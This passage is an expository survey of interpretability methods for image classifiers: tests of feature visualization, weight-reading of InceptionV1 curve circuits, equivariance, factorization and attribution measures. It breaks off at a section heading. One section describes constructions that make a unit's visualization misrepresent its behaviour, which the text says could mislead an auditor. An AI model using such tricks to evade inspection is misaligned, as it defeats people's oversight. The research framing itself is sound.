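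The 80% accuracy depends heavily on using extreme photographs. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the task with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, where one photograph in a hundred still activates the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimized images. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers used only photographs as references, accuracy fell further. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in these versions.

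This is the most damaging result in the series. In the same kind of network, Oikarinen and Weng traced only about a tenth of a unit's effect to the top 2% of images, so most of the effect comes from images on which people's predictions are already much worse.

The harder task may be unfair when a unit responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, since the references show only the first. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the activations and found one smooth distribution instead. This doesn't rule out such units, because a unit like the one that responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs could have a smooth distribution too. But even if the task is unfair in this way, the references left out much of what the unit does.

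The baseline can also be above chance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit responds to. This should have forced people to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

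In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer is ahead, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. Ruling out an answer in this way takes some knowledge of the unit, since what lowers a pre-activation is part of how the unit works. But the ReLU outputs zero for both slightly negative and very negative pre-activations, so the difference between them doesn't reach later layers.

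### Replacing the human judge

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly seven thousand units they count in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 human answers and cost about $25,000.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a program instead of people for the test. The program compares each of the two photographs with the nine strongly activating references, keeps the highest similarity for each, and picks the photograph with the higher value. It measures similarity with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce in a second vision network. The program matched human choices best in the early layers of ResNet-50, where its AUC (a measure of how well a score separates two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for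 perfect separation) reached 0.71. Agreement was worse in later layers, where people most need help.

The program often got nearly every answer right, which left little room to compare units. Klindt and colleagues therefore proposed an interpretability index that needs only the images that activate a unit most:

$$\mathrm{II}(u) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the $M$ images that most activate unit $u$, and the index is the average similarity over all pairs of them. The study used $M = 5$, which gives ten pairs. Five photographs of similar stripes give a high value, while three cars and two cats give a low one. In an early layer of ResNet-50, directions found by clustering activations scored higher on average than single units did.

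The index takes little compute and is repeatable, but it measures how similar the top images are, not how well anyone can predict the unit's behaviour, so the unit that responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs could get an excellent score.

Colin and colleagues describe a later study in which Zimmermann and others also automated the two-photograph task, using a measure of perceptual similarity. The automated scores correlate with human results. Judging by these scores, networks differ mainly in how many very hard units they have. Zimmermann and others link this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

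### Changing the visualization without changing the behaviour

All of these experiments used optimized images from networks that nobody had tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a unit's visualization is completely unrelated to what the unit does on photographs.

Their first construction starts with two output units of InceptionV1, one for feathers, with activation $f$, and one for donuts, with activation $d$. They add a small classifier whose output $e$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because the optimization begins with noise and never looks like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. In simplified form, the new unit's activation $a$ is

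$$b = \max(0,\, d - k e), \qquad c = \max(0,\, f - k(1-e)), \qquad a = b + c$$

where $k$ is a large constant. Suppose $d = 2$, $f = 5$ and $k = 100$. For a photograph, $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 5, so the new unit copies the feather unit. During feature visualization $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 0, so it copies the donut unit. Anyone who visualizes the new unit sees a donut, although on photographs it responds to feathers.

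The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second construction uses no classifier and relies on the fact that optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does. They added terms to ResNet-50 that are zero on photographs and become nonzero only at activations higher than photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

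Someone could use such a trick to mislead an auditor. For ordinary networks, the constructions prove only that a unit's visualization may not match its behaviour. The researchers' evidence that this happens without tampering comes from their comparison of activations in the unaltered InceptionV1, which covered only output units.

A weighted sum of two inputs is enough to see why a function's highest and lowest points reveal so little about the rest of it. Let

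$$g(x_1, x_2) = w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. Whatever $w$ is, the maximum is 1 at the point (1, 1) and the minimum is 0 at (0, 0), so a perfect visualization is the same for every such function. But the value at (1, 0) is $w$, which might be 0.1 or 0.9. With a single input the difficulty disappears, because only one straight line passes through the two known points.

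Geirhos and colleagues worked out what someone would have to know about a function beforehand for its extremes to be a reliable guide to the rest:

| What is known about the function beforehand | Reliable prediction of its value? | Reliable prediction of whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a trained neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, or always rises with its inputs, or is convex | No | No |
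| It changes by at most a known amount per unit of distance | No | Only if that amount is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Every network of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so knowing this about a unit doesn't help predict its behaviour. In practice, the most promising assumption is a limit on how fast the unit's activation can change as the image changes. If small changes to an image can change the activation only slightly, any photograph close to the optimized image must also activate the unit strongly. But this assumption seems to suit curve detectors poorly, because they are so sensitive to tiny changes in a drawn curve.

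People who scored 82% with optimized images had learned something from them, so real units are more predictable than the theorem's worst case. But the task was to choose between the two ends of a unit's range, close to the points that the optimization finds. The theorem gives no reason to expect the same success between those ends, and the 2023 experiment found little success there.

### Using several methods together

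Researchers who use feature visualization have a good reply to much of this: nobody should rely on it alone. As Geirhos and colleagues note, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. The usual advice is to look at real photographs as well, to check that the result applies to natural images. Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice but doubt it is enough, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can also manipulate which photographs activate its units most strongly.

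The covered-square experiment tested this combination by showing one group of workers five photographs and four optimized images for each unit. They did no better than workers who saw nine images of one kind. One reason is that the total stayed at nine, so the optimized images replaced some of the photographs. A more important reason may be that both kinds of image show only what activates the unit strongly, so combining them doesn't fill their largest gap, the unit's weaker responses.

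A stronger combination would include examples from the whole range, tuning curves and the unit's weights. None of the experiments with crowd workers gave them these. The nearest comparison is Cammarata's sorting of photographs for unit 379, although he worked alone and on one of the best understood units in the network. His result suggests that a thorough account can predict a unit's behaviour well beyond its top images, but we can't tell how many other units this is true of.

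Colin and colleagues gave their participants three aids together: an optimized image, nine photographs, and heat maps of where each photograph activated the feature. They studied six vision transformers, and they replaced single units with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Instead of choosing between two photographs, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score $s$ depends on $p$, the share of the new photograph's pixels with a heat-map value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and on $p_\mu$, the same share for the map's average value:

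$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of a map's pixels are below its average heat and someone clicks on a pixel at the 85th percentile, the score is 0.75. A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. Random clicks on this map would average 0.4, so the 0.5 that the researchers treat as chance is too high here.

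A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, while four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. People can clearly locate many of these features, but the experiment had no condition with fewer aids, so it doesn't show whether combining the aids helped.

In a second task, people described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking task and people agreed least about what its features were. So people can find a feature clear without being able to predict where it will be active.

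This matters for judging new ways of generating images. In a preprint of May 2026, Zhou and colleagues argue that optimization finds extreme images unlike those the network normally processes. They use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and push each step towards a higher activation. They aim for the set of images that differs least from ordinary photographs while having a given average activation.

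Four people and two AI systems rated sets of four images made for 100 directions in a DINOv3 network, without knowing which method had made each set. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, people gave the new method 2.92 and two older methods 1.92 and 1.95.

The raters did not predict activations for new photographs, so the study doesn't show that the clearer pictures are better explanations. It also left out real photographs, which had worked better than optimized images in the two-photograph tests. Zhou and colleagues warn that a preference for natural-looking pictures can hide unnatural-looking patterns that are important to the network.

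## Reading how a unit is built from its incoming weights

The experiments described so far test a unit on a limited set of images and reveal least about its weaker responses. The unit's incoming weights, together with the weights further upstream, determine its response to every possible image, and anyone who has the network has all of these weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with neuroscience, where even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would show only which cells connect, not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

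Researchers still rarely look at weights beyond the first layer, and Voss and colleagues see three obstacles. A weight can't be interpreted until someone works out what it connects. Many important connections are indirect and pass through other units. And there are too many weights to look at one by one.

### What one slice of weights shows

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional table, indexed by the upstream unit, the downstream unit, and the horizontal and vertical offset within the window. Picking one upstream unit and one downstream unit leaves a 2D slice, a small grid with one weight for each position in the window. Activity of the upstream unit at a given position excites the downstream unit (raises its pre-activation) if the weight there is positive, and inhibits it (lowers its pre-activation) if the weight is negative.

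Here is an invented slice for a 3×3 window:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The upstream unit excites the downstream one at three positions that form an arch. If the upstream unit responds to short curved segments, the downstream unit probably responds to a longer curve. If the upstream unit responds to fur, the same nine weights describe an arch of fur, which might be the top of an animal's head.

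We also need to know something about the downstream unit, because one slice shows the weights from only one of its inputs. A unit that receives this arch of curves might also need an eye underneath to activate, and then "curve detector" would be the wrong name.

The Circuits team uses feature visualizations as names for units, to keep track of which units a slice connects. *Visualizing Weights* compares them to the variable names a programmer invents when reverse engineering a program, so that "the value in register 7" becomes "the customer's age". A picture of a curve is easier to remember than "mixed3b, unit 379". But a visualization can misrepresent its unit, and the mistake then affects the reading of every slice that includes the unit.

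Another way to draw the same weights is to pick one position in the window and take the weights from all upstream units there. These weights are a direction in the upstream layer, so feature visualization can turn them into a picture. For one car-detecting unit, the pictures show car windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. Together, the pictures give a quick overview of the unit, but a single picture can't show that two unrelated things excite the unit at the same position.

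### A worked example

Suppose a curve unit has two important inputs, both from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. One responds to small curves in the same orientation and has a weight of +2 at each of three positions along the curve. The other responds to small curves facing the opposite way and has a weight of −1.5 at each of those positions. The bias is −3.

| Image | Same-orientation input at the three positions | Opposite-orientation input at the three positions | Pre-activation | Activation |
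|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 − 0 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Opposing curve | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 − 4.5 − 3 = −7.5 | 0 |
| Straight edge | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.4 − 1.8 − 3 = −2.4 | 0 |
| Dense texture with curves of both kinds | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 − 4.5 − 3 = −1.5 | 0 |

The bias alone would reject the straight edge, since 2.4 − 3 is negative. But without the negative weights, the texture would produce an activation of 3, and the unit could not distinguish it from a clean curve.

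An image with no curves, such as a blank wall, gives a pre-activation of −3, and an opposing curve gives an even lower value. The weights explain why the photographs for unit 379 showed the same order.

### The curve circuit

The real slices are 5×5. *Zoom In* shows the slice connecting an early curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. A short stretch of a large curve looks like a small, flatter curve that touches it, so the unit adds up evidence for small curves at each point along the large one. When the two units have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

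In slices between units with slightly different orientations, the positive weights are stronger at the end of the curve where the early detector's orientation fits better. A curve's direction changes along its length, so a small curve detector that is a few degrees off matches one end better than the other.

Earlier units are built the same way, going back to the first layer. Many units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at one orientation. Each is sensitive to the exact position of the edge and to which side is dark. Units in conv2d1 add up several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including pairs with dark and light swapped, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. Units in conv2d2 combine these responses along a path within a 3×3 window, so they respond to short lines and tiny curves. The next layer, mixed3a, has units for longer lines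 and early curves, and mixed3b has the curve detectors.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the article *Curve Circuits* in his Alignment Newsletter. He says the circuit has around 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1, and he describes it in a few sentences. In each step, a family of simpler shapes has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps build. The description can be this short mostly because of symmetry among the weights.

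### Equivariance

The slices of different curve detectors contain the same pattern at different angles. If one unit prefers a curve turned by 90 degrees relative to another's, its arc of positive weights is also turned by 90 degrees. Researchers call this equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, begin with the definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if, for every transformation $g$ in some set,

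$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten units' activations at one position, and $g$ is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. On the left side $g$ rotates the image around that position, and on the right side it moves each number along the list. If an image gives the activations (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the image rotated by 36 degrees gives (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). A function is invariant if rotating the image doesn't change the function's output, so that $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$.

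Engineers build one symmetry into every convolutional network. Each unit applies the same weights at every position, so moving the image moves the activations. Without this, a network would need thousands of copies of each curve detector, one for each place in the image. Some researchers design networks with rotation built in as well, but InceptionV1 is not one of them. It acquired this symmetry in training, at least approximately. In the weights it takes the form

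$$W_{T(a) \to T(b)} = W_{a \to b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are units at particular positions and $T$ rotates both the unit's preferred orientation and its position. A weight then depends only on how the two units are placed relative to each other. Two families of ten units have 100 slices between them but only ten relative angles, so someone who understands ten slices can work out the other 90.

Shah estimates that equivariance reduces what there is to understand about the curve circuit by a factor of about fifty. The estimate is hard to check, since rotation in a family of ten units would alone reduce it only tenfold. Other symmetries may account for the rest.

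A circuit can build a family of oriented units from inputs that have no orientation, or combine oriented units into one that has no orientation. A circle detector, for example, combines curve detectors of every orientation. Each curve orientation appears on a different side of a circle, so the weights from each curve detector are positive at a different point around the ring. The same arrangement recurs at several sizes, with small curves forming small circles in early layers and large curves forming large circles in mixed4a.

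Colour can have the same kind of symmetry. In some families, each unit responds to one hue in the centre of its receptive field and the opposite hue around it, and the family as a whole covers many hues. In a circuit that connects two such families, units with the same hue excite each other, units with slightly different hues inhibit each other, and the weights between units with very different hues are near zero. Other units respond to one hue on the left and its opposite on the right. For these, shifting the hue halfway around the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the pattern by 180 degrees, so the hue and rotation symmetries overlap.

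The inputs to line detectors also carry both orientation and hue, but the circuit keeps only the orientation. Colour contrast across a horizontal line excites the detector for that line, whatever the two colours are, while contrast along the line inhibits it.

The symmetry is never exact. A square grid of weights looks the same only when turned by a multiple of 90 degrees, so a 5×5 slice can't contain a perfect copy of another slice turned by 36 degrees. The orientations are also unevenly spaced. Olah and colleagues illustrate the curve circuit with four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their clean weights, but no two of ten evenly spaced detectors would differ by 90 degrees. They warn that a family may lack a member, and that one unit may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. Anyone who studies one unit and assumes the rest are copies will miss these differences.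 Researchers also have to look through many units to find the families in the first place.

A network need not develop such families even if its task has the symmetry. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) show that a ReLU network can be equivariant as a whole while its individual layers are not. They still conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have equivariant layers. The families in InceptionV1 are therefore an empirical finding about this network, with no mathematical guarantee that they will appear in others.

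Olah and colleagues also tested whether their families are real. They trained a network roughly like InceptionV1 in which they forced half of the units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they did not tune it, but in mixed3b it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of parted fur and other families that resemble those in InceptionV1. They count this as a successful prediction. It supports the list of families, though they compared only pictures of the units and not the weights.

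### A hand-written curve detector

People can easily see a pattern in a grid of numbers and invent an explanation for it. To test their explanation, the Circuits team wrote their own version of the circuit. In his 2020 talk, Olah calls this a "clean room reimplementation", which means working from a description instead of copying the original. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. According to Shah's summary, one author chose the values without looking at the original network.

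The team then showed drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations to the hand-written units and the originals, and the two sets responded similarly. This is strong evidence that the team's description contains a working algorithm for detecting curves, since nobody could have filled in 50,000 numbers correctly by luck. It is better evidence than a list of slices that each look plausible, since those might not work together.

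Shah notes that the copy was not robust to colours and textures "as in the original neural network", whose responses change little with the colour or brightness of a curve. The two versions agree on drawn curves against plain backgrounds, which don't test this robustness much. Some of the weights the team left out presumably supply the missing robustness. The contribution notes of *Curve Circuits* mention that shape units take input from texture units that grow more sophisticated from layer to layer, so the original circuit does more than assemble lines into curves.

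A successful copy also doesn't prove that the original works the same way, because two programs can compute the same output differently. Here the team had reason to think the methods were similar, because it had read the algorithm from the original weights.

A more demanding test would put the hand-written units into InceptionV1 and measure how well the network still classifies photographs. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda reports that the team did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. But he says that image models are not his field and that his account may contain errors, and he also lists how much performance a hand-coded version can recover as an open question. Olah's talk and Shah's summary describe only the comparison of responses. Until someone reports a figure for classification performance, it is safer to treat the hand-written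 circuit as a good imitation on drawn curves.

### Factoring the weights

A unit often has many slices that look alike. If twenty upstream units have nearly the same pattern of weights, we can describe the pattern once and list how strongly each unit follows it. Researchers do this with matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones.

High-low frequency detectors are the clearest case. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail or blur on the other, as when a sharp object stands against an out-of-focus background. Each has a preferred orientation, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two ways a network could produce this preference. The upstream units might already respond to a change in texture in a particular direction, in which case each detector would have a stripe of positive weights along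 the boundary. Alternatively, the upstream units might respond to texture regardless of direction, and the orientation would come from the arrangement of the detector's weights, which would be positive on one side and negative on the other.

Most of unit 110's large inputs from conv2d2 excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or the reverse. The same two groups of units also feed the other detectors, with the pattern rotated to a different angle.

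To check that the groups are real, the team used a one-sided non-negative factorization. Let $W_{i,(j,d)}$ be the weight from upstream unit $i$ to detector $j$ at offset $d$. The factorization approximates it as

$$W_{i,(j,d)} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} c_{ik}\, s_{k,(j,d)}, \qquad c_{ik} \ge 0$$

The number $c_{ik}$ is how much unit $i$ belongs to group $k$, and $s_{k,(j,d)}$ is the spatial pattern with which group $k$ feeds detector $j$. The method is one-sided because only the group memberships have to be non-negative.

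A small invented example shows what this restriction does. The four rows on the left are upstream units, and the columns are their weights at the left, middle and right of a detector's window:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & -0.9 \\ 0.6 & 0 & -0.6 \\ -0.4 & 0 & 0.4 \\ -0.2 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

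Without the restriction, a single pattern would be enough, with positive memberships for the first two units and negative ones for the others. The restriction makes the method separate the two kinds of unit, so each group is easier to interpret.

In the real network, feature visualization of one group gives a generic image of fine texture, and the other gives a smooth, blurry one. The team calls them the high-frequency (HF) factor and the low-frequency (LF) factor. Because these images alone could mislead, the team also tested the factors on drawn patterns of varying fineness and orientation. Both factors mostly ignored orientation, and each responded to the range of frequencies its name suggests.

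For six of the detectors, the factorization replaces 10,368 weights (192 upstream units at nine positions per detector) with 384 group memberships and 108 spatial weights. It also shows that "high frequency" corresponds to a direction across the upstream units rather than to any single unit, since the five largest memberships in the HF-factor range from 0.93 down to 0.55.

InceptionV1 may make this result look cleaner than it otherwise would, because its bottleneck already reduces the upstream layer to a small number of channels before the 3×3 windows, much as the factorization does. The team acknowledges this, but reports finding similar factors in other networks without such a bottleneck.

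Unit 181 of conv2d2 is an exception. It contributes to high-low detector 70 as though it were simply a high-frequency unit, even though it already responds to a contrast between two textures and so would be expected to have a positive stripe down the middle of its slice. The team guesses that it may respond more strongly to fine texture overall.

Factoring is less helpful for units that combine opposite cases. *Visualizing Weights* warns that for a boundary detector, one factor can contain detectors of both high-to-low and low-to-high transitions, which makes the factor as confusing as a polysemantic unit. The factors also aren't aligned with the ReLUs, which act on each unit separately. And if researchers choose new factors for every unit they study, their accounts are hard to connect, because the output of one circuit no longer appears as an input to the next.

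### Absence as a feature

Sometimes a unit's large weights are nearly all negative. One unit in mixed3a responds to black-and-white regions, and its main inputs are units that detect various colours, all of which inhibit it. The Circuits team summarizes it as a logical formula:

$$\text{NOT}\,(\text{colour}_1 \text{ OR } \text{colour}_2 \text{ OR } \dots)$$

A weighted sum with a ReLU can compute this. Give each colour input a weight of −1 and set the bias to 1:

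$$a = \max(0,\; 1 - c_1 - c_2 - \dots - c_n)$$

With no colour present, the activation is 1. If any colour unit reaches an activation of 1, the sum falls to zero or below, and adding a second colour does not change the output. Between these cases the formula only approximates a logical operation, whose output is either true or false. For example, a faint colour with an activation of 0.3 leaves the unit at 0.7.

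The negative weights show that grey matters to the unit because it lacks colour. Someone who looked only for what excites the unit would find it puzzling, because an optimized image could show grey patterns but not why their greyness matters.

### Expanded weights

Related units in later layers respond to black and white in the centre of their receptive field and colour around it. *Visualizing Weights* describes unit 208 of mixed3b, whose strongest inputs are five units in mixed3a that each compare black-and-white regions with coloured ones. The weights from these five units are hard to interpret together. To see their combined effect, we can skip mixed3a and look at how the units of conv2d2 affect unit 208.

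Expanded weights are an answer to this question. If $W_{ij}$ are the weights from upstream unit $i$ to middle unit $j$, and $V_{jk}$ are those from unit $j$ to downstream unit $k$, the expanded weight is

$$E_{ik}(d) = \sum_j \sum_{d'} W_{ij}(d - d')\, V_{jk}(d')$$

This multiplies the weights along each route from $i$ to $k$ and adds the products. Suppose $i$ connects to $k$ through two middle units. The weights from $i$ to these units are 2 and −1, and the weights from them to $k$ are 3 and 4, respectively. The expanded weight is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. In practice, researchers replace every ReLU and other non-linear step with its nearest linear equivalent, then use software to calculate a gradient through the network.

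The eighteen largest expanded weights from conv2d2 to unit 208 show that colour in the centre inhibits the unit. The team also uses expanded weights to read connections through the bottlenecks. The 5×5 slices of the curve circuit are products of this kind, so they already leave out one ReLU.

When an expanded weight leaves out a ReLU, a negative value can mean that an input cancels excitation from other inputs but can't inhibit the downstream unit by itself. Suppose a bottleneck unit computes $h = \max(0,\, x - y)$ and excites the downstream unit with a weight of 2, so the expanded weight from $y$ is −2. If $x = 5$ and $y = 3$, $y$ lowers the downstream pre-activation from 10 to 4. But if $x = 0$ and $y = 3$, $h$ is 0 with or without $y$, so $y$ has no effect.

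Expanded weights can also hide a strong connection completely. Take a downstream unit that responds to any difference between two inputs:

$$C = \max(0,\, x - y) + \max(0,\, y - x)$$

The two routes from $x$ to $C$ have weight products of 1 × 1 and −1 × 1, so the expanded weight is 0. The same is true for $y$. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 5 while $y$ stays at 1 raises $C$ from 0 to 4, so an input can matter even when its expanded weight is 0.

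For example, unit 345 of mixed3b in InceptionV1 detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors for a vertical boundary excite it strongly, whichever side has the fine detail. This is useful because an object has an edge whether the object or the background is in focus. In the formula, $x$ and $y$ correspond to fine detail on the left and on the right, the two terms correspond to high-low frequency detectors facing opposite ways, and $C$ corresponds to the boundary detector.

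Unit 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, a boundary detector. This influence almost disappears in the expanded weights from unit 89 to unit 345, because the two routes between them cancel. The layer-by-layer weights show that fine texture is one of several cues unit 345 uses, along with edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. Relying on the expanded weights alone would lead to the mistaken conclusion that fine texture is irrelevant to this unit.

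Voss and colleagues suggest ways to avoid this problem while still skipping layers. One is to calculate the gradient for a particular image, with the ReLUs in place. In the example, the gradient of $C$ with respect to $x$ is +1 when $x = 5$ and $y = 1$, and −1 when the values are swapped. Other options are to search for the largest gradient that any image produces, or to collect gradients from many images and factor them into typical cases. All of these need activations as well as weights, so they lose some of the advantage of weights, which hold for every image at once.

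A zero expanded weight may therefore mean either no connection or two strong ones that cancel. A large expanded weight is more reliable evidence that a route exists, but as the bottleneck example shows, the route may not be active on a given image.

### The small weights

All of these readings concentrate on the largest weights. A curve detector in mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a, and a diagram of its five strongest inputs shows 125 of them, or about 2%. *Zoom In* acknowledges that the curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role was not understood.

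Whether this matters depends on how the small weights combine. Suppose a unit has 2,500 small inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 in size and an activation of 1. If their signs are unrelated, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is $0.05 \times \sqrt{2500} = 2.5$. If they all have the same sign on some kind of image, the total is 125. By comparison, the curve unit's three positive weights contributed 6 in the worked example. So the small weights could add only minor noise, or they could determine the unit's output on images that nobody has examined.

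A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance when upstream units differ in how active they are. A weight of 0.1 from a unit with a typical activation of 50 adds 5 to the downstream unit's input, while a weight of 2 from a unit that is almost always inactive usually adds nothing.

Some of the small weights may belong to features that the unit's name leaves out. Unit 376 of mixed3b, a boundary detector that receives input from high-low frequency detectors, prefers boundaries with fur on one side. When Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder, the unit appeared to split into two features, a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. If this is right, the unit's incoming weights are a mixture of two sets, and describing it as a boundary detector explains only one of them. Researchers relying on that description could easily dismiss the fur-related weights as noise.

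*Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much small weights contribute to a unit's behavior, and cites polysemantic units as a sign that it could be a lot. It suggests that networks trained to have few non-zero weights might help answer the question, but calls it speculative to draw conclusions from them about ordinary networks. An ordinary network's weights aren't enough to answer it, because how much a small weight contributes also depends on how active its upstream unit is on real images.

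## Measuring what a unit contributes to later units

Weight times activation is exactly what a unit adds to a pre-activation in the next layer, but it may not match the unit's effect on the activation after the ReLU. Suppose an upstream unit with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to a downstream unit whose bias and other inputs sum to −1.5. The downstream pre-activation is 0.5, and so is the activation. Removing the upstream unit lowers the pre-activation by 2, to −1.5, but lowers the activation by only 0.5, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. Each further layer adds more ReLUs, and researchers have proposed several measures that handle them differently.

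### The measures

Let $F$ be a later unit's activation or the network's score for a category, and let $a_j$ be the activation of the unit under study. The cheapest measure puts the gradient in place of the weight:

$$a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

This is exact if $F$ is a weighted sum of the units in that layer. Otherwise it assumes that $F$ would keep changing at its current rate as the activation fell to zero, so it gives 2 in the example above.

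Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use gradients from many images instead of one. They start from a baseline, such as a black picture, and fade the real image in. At each step they multiply the small change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that step, then add up the products. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full image), the unit's conductance is

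$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The conductances of all the units in a layer sum to $F$ for the image minus $F$ for the baseline. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that conductance is equivalent to applying integrated gradients, an established way of dividing a score among pixels, to a hidden layer.

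Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides its score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. A unit $j$ that has received relevance $R_j$ passes it back to its inputs in proportion to what they added to its pre-activation:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = W_{ij}\, a_i$$

In the ordinary method, $m_j$ is 1 for every unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) sets $m_j$ to 1 for the units being studied in a layer and to 0 for the others. Suppose only a unit for fur has $m_j = 1$. It has received 6 points of the score for "dog", and its three inputs added 3, 1 and −1 to its pre-activation of 3. The inputs then receive 6, 2 and −2 points, with no relevance from other units in the layer.

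Researchers used this method to trace a unit that responds to animals on branches in VGG-16, another image classifier. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the unit's relevance came from lower units that respond to horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. For example, inputs of 3 and −2.9 leave a pre-activation of 0.1, so they receive 30 and −29 times the unit's own relevance. Researchers therefore use modified rules in practice.

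Ablation changes the network instead of analysing it. The experimenter replaces the unit's activation with zero or with its average $\mu_j$, recomputes the later layers and records the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = F(a_j) - F(0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = F(a_j) - F(\mu_j)$$

Zero ablation removes a unit's entire contribution to the next unit, while mean ablation removes only the part that differs from its average contribution, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for components of language models. For example, if a unit's average activation is 4, its activation on the current image is 5 and its weight to the next unit is 2, zero ablation lowers the next unit's pre-activation by 10 and mean ablation lowers it by 2.

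Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the $n$ units of a network as the team. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when only the units in the set $S$ are working. Unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

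Equivalently, suppose all units are switched off and then switched back on one at a time. Unit $i$'s credit is the rise in performance when it returns, averaged over all possible orders. This is the only formula that meets four conditions: interchangeable units get equal credit, units that never affect performance get none, a unit's credit for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its credits for each, and all the units' credits add up to the total rise in performance.

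### Two units that can replace each other

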